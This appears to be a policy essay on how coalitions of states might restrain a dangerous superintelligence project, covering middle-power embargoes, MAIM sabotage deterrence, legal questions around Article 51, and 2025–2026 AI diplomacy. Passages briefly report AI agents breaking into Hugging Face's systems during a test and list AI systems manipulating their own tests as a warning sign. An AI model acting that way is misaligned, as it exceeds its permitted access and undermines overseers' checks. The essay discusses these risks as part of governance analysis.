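Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have a plan for middle powers that assumes neither superpower will help at first. Middle powers are states with some economic or diplomatic weight but no realistic chance of winning an AI race. The organisations' paper *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that these states would lose diplomatic leverage if companies under a superpower's jurisdiction automated much of their economies. The states' alternative to resisting is to ally with one superpower and hope it respects their sovereignty after it wins.

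The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of world output and 20 per cent of world population. By rough 2025 figures, the European Union and India together would just meet both thresholds. Before the agreement took effect, members could show that they were willing to take part without taking on the full burden or provoking anyone.

The members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of their AI services. As an outsider crossed more red lines, they would move to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The members would agree on each step in advance and take it together, so that the target knew what to expect and could not aim its retaliation at a single country. The target could end the penalties by accepting inspections of chips and training like those in MIRI's draft. The designers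 hope that a large enough coalition would eventually lead the superpowers to race to join it instead, since either could badly hurt the other by joining.

The two tests measure a coalition's size but not its control over the chip supply. As MIRI notes, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading processors, and Korean firms make much of the memory. A coalition could pass both tests without Taiwan or South Korea and have little to withhold. Which countries join matters more than how many do, as Chowdhry and colleagues found in their study of the Iran sanctions.

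Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the plan for its honesty about what stopping a superpower would take, but calls it an "all-in strategy with no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". The United States could offer one member a trade deal and threaten another with tariffs. Coalition members often backslide even when the target is weak, and the United States controls the dollar, which was enough to drive European companies out of Iran in 2018. Forethought, a research organisation, instead advises middle powers to help the United States beat China and bargain for a share of the benefits. Such an offer from the United States would tempt many governments.

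Supporters of the plan concede that its first version does not address the risk of members being bribed to leave. They suggest heavy penalties for leaving. More fundamentally, they argue that a government that expects an American superintelligence to end its independence, even if all goes well, has little reason to accept a bribe. This is plausible for a government that really believes it. But that belief would have to survive elections and recessions in dozens of countries, and the plan needs governments to hold it early, before the danger is obvious.

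Isolation also may not stop a state that expects a decisive win. Leaders who think superintelligence is two to five years away might accept enormous losses to get there first. A model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide here. Suppose a state considers a nuclear first strike that costs *I* and destroys the enemy's arsenal with probability *π*. If it fails, retaliation does damage *D*. The strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

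*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must exceed about 12 when the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, and 910 when it has a 10 per cent chance. Retaliation therefore makes waiting the safe choice. But waiting is not safe in the model's AI race, because the loser ends up with almost nothing and also suffers the disaster if the winner loses control of its system. Trade penalties make racing more expensive, but they may no longer matter to a state that has won.

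The plan's supporters accept much of this but reply that penalties could still slow a superpower's programme while the middle powers prepare to threaten force. The middle powers would then be threatening a nuclear-armed state that believed it was close to victory, so the plan depends heavily on starting early.

The plan might be fairly calming early on, because Beijing and Washington would each find it harder to dismiss pressure from Brazil, Japan and Germany as the other's plot. But the coalition cannot promise either superpower that the other will stop too. If China joined first, the United States would face its main rival and much of the world in one bloc, and would have to decide whether to give way or finish its AI project quickly. The last holdout would have the most reason to gamble at the point the plan's designers regard as success.

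### Sabotage without a coalition

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a treaty could stop a dangerous AI project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because states would cheat on a treaty that nobody could verify or enforce. They also reject a national crash programme to get ahead, since rivals would see and attack it.

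Hendrycks and colleagues instead expect a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which each power knows that rivals will sabotage any bid for dominance before it succeeds. The sabotage might begin with spying and covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or broader hostilities. The standoff needs no formal agreement as long as governments understand the situation. Hendrycks and colleagues do want states to cooperate in keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small pariah states.

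The clearest trigger in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. The paper describes 10,000 copies of a system that matches the best researchers and works a hundred times faster. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the standoff to nuclear deterrence, which also had to be maintained. They recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear, build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify these sites. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reveal only whether a site complies, would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

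MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) mainly objects that violations are hard to detect. A model built to write better software may also be better at AI research, and a state can move towards fully automating that research in steps too small to justify an attack. By the time rivals notice an intelligence recursion, it may be too late to respond. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make states accept inspections, but rivals would already need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

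Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "enough", and nobody has tested them. They add that minor sabotage could itself warn a rival that it has gone too far. Relying on such warnings seems risky, because the rival might mistake a sabotaged training run for an accident.

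MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay. In tabletop exercises that one of its researchers joined, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued, but more slowly. Real deterrence would then need threats against targets outside AI, which are more likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is useful in itself. A state that wanted to carry on would have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions.

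Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND raise another objection: a state that stops its project loses about as much as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it may as well try to finish. Pauly's prisoner faces the same problem. MAIM partly answers this objection because it targets only the most dangerous work and leaves ordinary AI business alone. A state that complies keeps that business, which a wider attack might destroy, provided that its rivals can tell the two kinds of work apart.

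Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison weakens their case, because MAIM depends on rivals being able to see each other's projects, and the 2025 attacks on Iran left inspectors able to see much less of the programme.

MAIM could be calming between equals, as mutual vulnerability was for Washington and Moscow. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it would at least be calmer than a secret, fortified race. But every threat would come from a rival that also gained commercially and militarily from the target's delay. No neutral member would vouch for the demand, and no partner would hold the attacker to its promise. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They attribute this risk to the race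 itself rather than to MAIM.

### Does dangerous research count as an armed attack?

All three proposals treat force as a kind of self-defence. Scher and colleagues base Article XII on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". They argue that a superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, and so quickly that states may have to defend themselves before an attack occurs. Members of the middle-power coalition would formally declare that the most dangerous AI research is an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war.

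This stretches Article 51 a long way, because training a model uses no force against anyone. Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. The traditional test, which comes from a dispute over a British raid on the steamboat *Caroline* in 1837, requires a need so urgent that it leaves no other choice and no time to deliberate. A project that takes months and might not succeed hardly meets that test. A loss of control would also be an accident rather than an attack. Almost no government accepted Israel's similar claim about the Osiraq reactor.

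Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description better fits a bid for AI dominance. They expect norms to change once governments understand the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. International law does change with what states accept, but any state could use a looser definition of an armed attack. If the United States could call a Chinese data centre an armed attack, China could say the same of an American one.

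Members of an agreement could promise in advance not to treat strikes on each other's facilities as aggression, as MIRI's draft provides. They could not waive the rights of non-members, and the UN Charter would still override their treaty. Chapter VII of the Charter, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, would be a firmer basis, but it gives power to the Security Council rather than individual states. Washington and Beijing could use it together if Russia, Britain and France did not veto the action. The middle powers could never use it against a superpower with a veto, so their plan relies most on the self-defence argument.

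### How far shared fear could replace force

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states may need little enforcement of any kind. They start from a belief held by people who favour racing, that superintelligence would give its owner complete military superiority. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of so powerful a system would also threaten its makers, and the few people who did control it could overthrow their own government. Informed leaders should therefore prefer that nobody build it.

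The disagreement is about which game the rival states are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma and rejects it. Katzke and Futerman propose a trust dilemma instead. Both papers use illustrative numbers for what each outcome is worth to a state.

| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
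| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the trust dilemma, it should race only if it expects its rival to race. Suppose that in a trust dilemma mutual restraint is worth 10 to the state, racing alone 2, both racing 1, and holding back alone 0. If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one in nine. Inspections could then be far from perfect and still give the state enough confidence to hold back. But this result depends on how bad it would be to win the race alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, restraint would be better only if the state put the chance of its rival holding back above one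 half.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which fear of losing control does not stop a government from building superintelligence. An American government expects a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds one, but goes ahead because it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one otherwise, which it thinks would be equally bad. They think inspections could prevent this by raising trust, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres and would be easy to distinguish from everyday AI. In that case the danger of war "may be enforcement enough". MIRI's objection to MAIM, that dangerous abilities come bundled with ordinary improvements, applies equally to this proposal.

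An arrangement based on shared fear would not leave anyone without a way out, since it threatens nobody in particular, but it would not stop a leader who was not afraid. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that some powerful people will want the project's rewards whatever the risk, so others cannot deter them and must instead make the project impossible. MIRI therefore prefers a wartime alliance to nonproliferation as a model. In such alliances, the United States and Britain fought beside the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan.

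Nonproliferation lets some states keep a dangerous technology and denies it to others, whereas MIRI wants nobody to have superintelligence until it is safe, including the coalition members that enforce the rule. The wartime model also explains why rivals might accept heavy costs, since the Second World War took more than 40 per cent of American output at its peak. A wartime coalition is also temporary, and its members plan for what comes afterwards, as the Allies did when they designed the postwar financial system in 1944.

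MIRI admits that the danger from AI is less clear than an invading army, is not external in the same way, and may not be possible to defeat. The second difference seems the most serious, because every leading member of an AI coalition could secretly build the dangerous AI it had joined to prevent. The wartime alliance against Germany did not face this risk, and its members did not have to open their most valuable factories to one another's inspectors.

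The alliance is also a poor model for how to treat the target. In 1943 the Allies demanded unconditional surrender rather than offering assurances, whereas MIRI's own draft lists the conditions under which an attack must stop. The comparison with the Allies helps explain why rivals might join, but a coalition that wanted a government to give up a project without a fight would do better to copy the talks with Libya.

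### Promises from a state that may soon be stronger

A government that gives up its project must also believe that the others will not use theirs against it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They note that this may not be technically possible, but rivals could still start a war if they believed it was.

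Patell and Guest see two obstacles to a believable promise. The first is that AI could change the balance of power so much that penalties for breaking a promise become trivial. An ambitious government could keep its promise until it was dominant and then break it. The second is that intentions change, because new leaders take office or because power tempts the current ones. Iran faced an ordinary version of this second problem when Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA.

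Public pledges would help only a little, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest suggest adding other measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that developers set for their AI models. They also discuss guarantees that would make violating that sovereignty difficult or impossible, though the strongest of these depend on technology that does not exist yet.

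They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals are unsure whether dominance is possible, whether the United States will achieve it and whether it would abuse its power. A modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent war, and it might need to last only until the rival caught up. A state that had handed over its chips under MIRI's draft, or had never been allowed to buy them, could not count on catching up. Its safety would depend on Washington and Beijing continuing to obey the limits themselves.

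## Whether such an AI coalition could form now

As of late 2026, neither the United States nor China has accepted an international limit on the AI it may build. The two governments have agreed to talk and to open a line for reporting serious incidents. Other governments have signed appeals, and a smaller group restricts chip exports. A coalition against a rogue AI project would have to build on these arrangements.

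| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on chips and chipmaking machines, since 2022 | United States, Japan, the Netherlands and some other suppliers | To license their own exports, mainly so as to restrict China |
| Pax Silica, since December 2025 | United States and partner countries | To cooperate on supplies of minerals, energy and chips |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | China and 28 other countries | To share AI with developing countries |
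| Leaders' call at the UN, September 2026 | 20 states and the European Commission | To work on testing, incident reports and perhaps a new institution |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | United States and China | To meet, and to keep a channel open for incidents |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Six governments, ten companies and four research or advocacy groups | To test models by common methods and publish some results |

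### What the arrangements commit anyone to

Only the chip controls have much force. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for selling China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it usually refused applications. It also claimed authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology, much as secondary sanctions apply to foreign banks. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make chipmaking machines that American firms cannot replace, added their own controls in 2023. No treaty binds the three governments, so each can change its rules when it likes. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an older group that coordinates export controls on sensitive goods, was of little use because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member.

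The US State Department launched Pax Silica to make the whole AI supply chain less dependent on China. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and India joined in February 2026. The declaration is not legally binding. Like the chip controls, it concerns who may have the technology, so a member could train any model without breaking a promise to the others.

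Washington and Beijing reached their own agreement when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. A White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems that far exceed people. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Some people compared it to the Cold War link between Washington and Moscow popularly called the "red telephone". That link helped leaders avoid misunderstandings but did not limit weapons.

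The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it. According to the Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against security risks and for AI that stays under human control. The account does not mention guardrails.

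The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific promise, telling an interviewer that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would restrict how armed forces use AI, but not what companies or armies build. Trump also opposed worldwide AI rules at the Shenzhen gathering, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

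The other governments have asked for more without promising more. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway, with 18 other states and the European Commission, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want companies to submit to independent testing before release, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The text does not define the thresholds or specify what the states would do once convened. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council was among the first signatories.

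Two days later the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes their requests. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to check one another. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted fast, shared incident reports. The day before they spoke, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice.

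France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed a declaration on 9 November. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, covering misuse and loss of control, and publish non-sensitive findings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. The first list of signatories includes neither Google nor any Chinese developer.

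The EU's AI Act comes closest to a penalty. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or order a model off the market. But the Act mainly covers products on sale in Europe. It does not ban any training run, and a developer that kept a dangerous system for its own use could largely avoid it.

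Campaigners have been more explicit than any government. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, and he responded to the September speeches with a list of demands. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) asks every country to halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and to shut non-compliant companies out of its market. No group of governments has yet put both a forbidden project and a penalty in one document.

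### How the chip controls look from Beijing

American chip controls already give Chinese leaders some reason to feel encircled. In March 2023, five months after the first restrictions, Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were engaged in "all-around containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. He was describing Western policy in general, of which the chip controls were the newest part. China had by then complained about the controls to the World Trade Organization, where the United States replied that national security was not a matter for trade judges.

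American officials say the controls protect their country's security and leave most trade alone. In 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that they were a "technology blockade" and said they covered a narrow slice of technology. After Shenzhen, Bessent likewise said the United States did not want to separate the two economies, but "we just need to de-risk". He argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computers.

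Washington may be sincere about all this, but that doesn't change how the policy feels to China. The controls also share a defect with the Security Council's 1977 arms embargo on South Africa, in that neither sets conditions its target could meet to end it. Sullivan said in 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies, and no Chinese government can comply with that aim.

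The Trump administration has made the aim of the controls less clear. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a second-tier AI chip, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. This suggests that the controls depend partly on price. But on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened them again, this time also restricting foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence.

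Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was building its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. South Africa's state arms company grew similarly under the embargo. If China succeeds, the controls will have removed much of the leverage that a later coalition might need.

China has supporters, and it uses the complaint to recruit. Its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization includes no major Western democracy and offers developing countries a share in the technology. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council in September that safety measures must not turn into "instruments of denial of technology". Paul's fear of an "atomic colonialism" has reappeared over AI before any AI treaty exists. Roytburg adds that Xi's main requests in Washington that week included looser chip controls.

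This history would hurt the credibility of any coalition that later accused a Chinese company of running a rogue project. The coalition would withhold the same goods, supplied by the same few countries, and Beijing could plausibly call it the old campaign under a new name. A rule that stopped American companies at the same threshold would be the best evidence against that charge.

Promises from American companies might not reassure Beijing either. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

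### A violation that nobody has defined

States could argue about whether Iraq or Iran had broken nuclear rules because the NPT set out their duties. The IAEA measured uranium in kilograms, and its Board voted on non-compliance. AI has no comparable treaty, inspection agency or process for finding non-compliance.

During a test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. A UN-backed scientific panel later warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and Hugging Face's chief executive then described the attack to the Security Council. But the panel has no inspectors, and neither it nor the Council had an agreed international limit against which to judge OpenAI's conduct.

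The most likely targets also hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) lists veto holders' ability to protect themselves or their allies from referral and sanctions as one weakness of the nuclear system, and it recommends that AI rules include some way to prevent this. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force under Chapter VII. The United States or China could therefore veto a resolution against its own project, and the Charter cannot be amended without the consent of both.

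The General Assembly could hold a vote that no state can veto. Since 2022 it has met to debate every veto in the Security Council, and a 1950 resolution allows it to recommend joint measures when the Council is deadlocked. In March 2022, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. Such a vote can make a coalition look more legitimate, but no state has to act on it.

Snapback might be another way round a veto. An AI treaty could list penalties and suspend them for as long as each member complied. If China accused the United States of a breach, it could veto the continued suspension, and the penalties would take effect however Washington voted. But each superpower would be giving its main rival the power to trigger worldwide sanctions against it. A great power might also refuse to accept the result, as Russia did in Iran's case.

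Lawyers disagree about how much new law AI requires. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, and Beatrice Walton argue that the AI companies' warnings justify urgent regulation under international law. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) leaves open whether international law is the right tool. A commentary in Just Security, an American law journal, argues that many existing rules already apply, whatever the technology. One is the ban on using force, which protects the state hosting a dangerous project as well as its neighbours.

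Those who want new institutions mostly start from the IAEA. A post on the international-law site Völkerrechtsblog starts from a proposal China made in July 2025 and argues that AI needs its own agency. China has since founded its own organisation, so the world may end up with two agencies that do not recognise each other's findings. Craig Martin and Michael Kelly address what an agency would check in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), arguing that governments can constrain advanced AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

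Shlomit Wagman, a lawyer who led Israel's authority against money laundering, would define the violation by its early signs. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) she proposes that the two governments agree in advance on indicators such as these:

- a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- more sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their own tests
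- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual growth in computing use
- development methods that leave people less able to see what the systems are doing

Under Wagman's proposal, specified work would slow or stop if the indicators showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. She wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and expensive enough, that a rival would rather comply, though she does not expect perfect verification. Because her approach acts on trends, it partly answers MIRI's objection that nobody can see the moment when research becomes dangerous. But several of the trends are visible only from inside a company, and a government that wanted to continue could dispute every reading.

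Wagman also chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. It has no founding treaty and no powers like the Security Council's. It writes standards, sends experts to assess countries and publishes a blacklist, which has long included North Korea and Iran. Banks everywhere avoid the listed countries or charge them more. A similar body for AI could name a dangerous project without a Council vote. However, the Task Force works because banks fear losing access to the largest financial centres, and those centres would have to act against their own side if the list named an American company.

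### Washington and Beijing against a third country

If a rich, medium-sized state outside any agreement bought chips through intermediaries, hired experienced researchers and started building a data centre for a training run that both superpowers considered unsafe, the superpowers might have little time to respond. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines a similar case and notes that developers have built a large data centre in as little as four months and plan to build far larger ones in twelve. The Security Council took more than four years to impose its first sanctions on Iran after the Natanz plant was exposed.

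The United States and China would together control most of what the project needs. American companies design the leading chips, and American allies and partners make the chips and the machines used to produce them. China produces the main alternative chips, refines most of the world's rare earths and publishes many of the best free models. If China joined the embargo, the target would lose the large outside supplier that kept Iran and North Korea trading. The embargo would not remove chips already in the country or models already on its computers, so it would work best against a project that still needed to grow.

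The two governments would have to certify the danger from their own intelligence, since no agency could do it. The United States and Britain did this before invading Iraq in 2003, and their claims were wrong. A joint accusation would be more persuasive than one from either government alone, because rivals seldom agree on a false charge that benefits only one of them. The incident channel could carry the evidence between the two capitals, but it would do less to convince the target, which would want to see the evidence.

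If Washington and Beijing agreed, only Russia, France or Britain could veto a Security Council resolution. Russia might do so to protect itself or a partner. The two governments could then restrict exports without the Council, but their restrictions would not bind other states, and chips could travel through third countries, as coal and oil have for North Korea.

The costs would be small for a group of this strength. In Chowdhry and colleagues' model, China would have lost almost nothing by joining the Iran sanctions, and a ban on chip sales to one customer would probably cost it even less. Low costs should also reduce backsliding, although either superpower might be tempted to quietly admit the project's researchers to learn what they knew. Force would be harder to use against a target with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to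 war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless, and the same caution would protect India or France.

In return, the coalition could offer supervised access to computing and a ban on seeking regime change, as MIRI's draft suggests. Two rival guarantors might be more believable than one, since each would object if the other took advantage of the target. But a government that gave up its project would see both guarantors continue theirs, unless they accepted the same limits. It would also remember that Libya's guarantors voted together or abstained in 2011.

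The outsider would also strain the superpowers' agreement. Finke thinks a signatory would most plausibly claim a right to leave if a non-member state gained a realistic chance of overtaking it. He recommends four months' notice, rather than the twelve in MIRI's draft, so that members could still stay ahead of a newcomer. Shorter notice makes joining easier for governments, but it gives the others less time to react when a member leaves for a worse reason.

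Finke also asks when the limits should end. He looked at arms-control and environmental agreements, including the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention, and found none with specific criteria for deciding when the treaty had achieved its purpose. For AI he recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. A target would then know that the ban was temporary, whereas South Africa and Iraq had less reason to believe that the sanctions against them were.

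This coalition has stronger means and a clearer shared interest than the other possible one. Washington and Beijing have not yet publicly discussed what they would do about anyone else's project, and they still disagree about chips. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A shared definition of an incident would be a modest result, but this coalition could not start without one.

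### Middle powers against an American or Chinese project

The 20 states behind the September call are the obvious recruits for a coalition of middle powers. By rough 2025 figures, they have about 15 per cent of world output and 6 per cent of world population, short of the middle-power plan's threshold of 20 per cent for each. The European Commission also signed the call, and counting the whole European Union raises the figures to about 25 and 9 per cent. Meeting the population threshold would still require India or several other very large countries. India has so far chosen to join Washington's supply-chain group.

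The call's signatories also lack most of the inputs. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, signed, but Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which supply most of the other essential parts of the chip supply chain, did not. All three rely on the United States for their defence, so withholding chips from it would be an enormous risk. ASML's machines also contain American components, which Washington could cut off in response. Even a complete embargo would work slowly, because the chips already in American data centres would run for years.

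The same suppliers couldn't threaten to cut a Chinese project off from their best machines and chips, because they already withhold them under the American-led controls. They could offer to resume sales, which might be a stronger inducement than any new penalty, but Washington would probably refuse to allow it.

The remaining tool is restricting access to customers, which Aguirre wants every country to do. Europe's market is large enough to matter to any AI company, and the AI Act gives the European Commission the legal power to bar a model from it. Losing European sales would hurt a company that depended on revenue much more than one funded by investors or a government in the hope of a decisive lead.

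It would be hard to certify that a project is dangerous, because the accused would hold most of the evidence. The companies that signed the Paris declaration have promised to publish evaluation results unless they are sensitive, and results showing that a project is dangerous are likely to be sensitive. National testing institutes, including Britain's, examine models with the developers' cooperation. They could report a refusal to cooperate, which the IAEA has often treated as a warning sign, but they could not enter a data centre in Texas or Guizhou.

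The target would veto any action in the Security Council, so coalition members whose laws require a UN resolution could not impose sanctions. The European Union can impose sanctions without a resolution, but only if all 27 governments agree, so a single government could block them in exchange for a trade deal.

International law does offer states one peaceful remedy they can use without the Council, known as countermeasures. If another state breaks an obligation towards it, a state may suspend some of its own obligations in return, as long as the response is proportionate and involves no force. A middle power could argue that a government breaks such an obligation when it knowingly lets a company on its territory endanger other countries. The argument is stronger after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face than before any harm has happened, when stopping the project would matter most.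 Trade rules also contain a security exception, and the United States would be in a poor position to deny it to others because it has invoked the exception for its own chip controls.

The coalition's own members would suffer most of the damage. Their companies and public services use American software and cloud computing, and many of their armies depend on American weapons. European firms did not defy American sanctions on Iran in 2018, when they had far less business at risk than they would in a dispute with the United States. A dispute with China would threaten members' exports and their supplies of rare earths, though Washington might help cover the losses.

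Middle powers could not promise either superpower that the other would stop, so on their own they have little to offer in exchange for a halt. They could be more useful as a third party whose findings both sides accept. The United States and China would not admit each other's inspectors to their laboratories today, but either might tolerate a team from Singapore, Norway or Kenya. The signatories of the September call have already asked for an institution that could do this work, and they could start training its staff and agreeing on its tests before either superpower joins.
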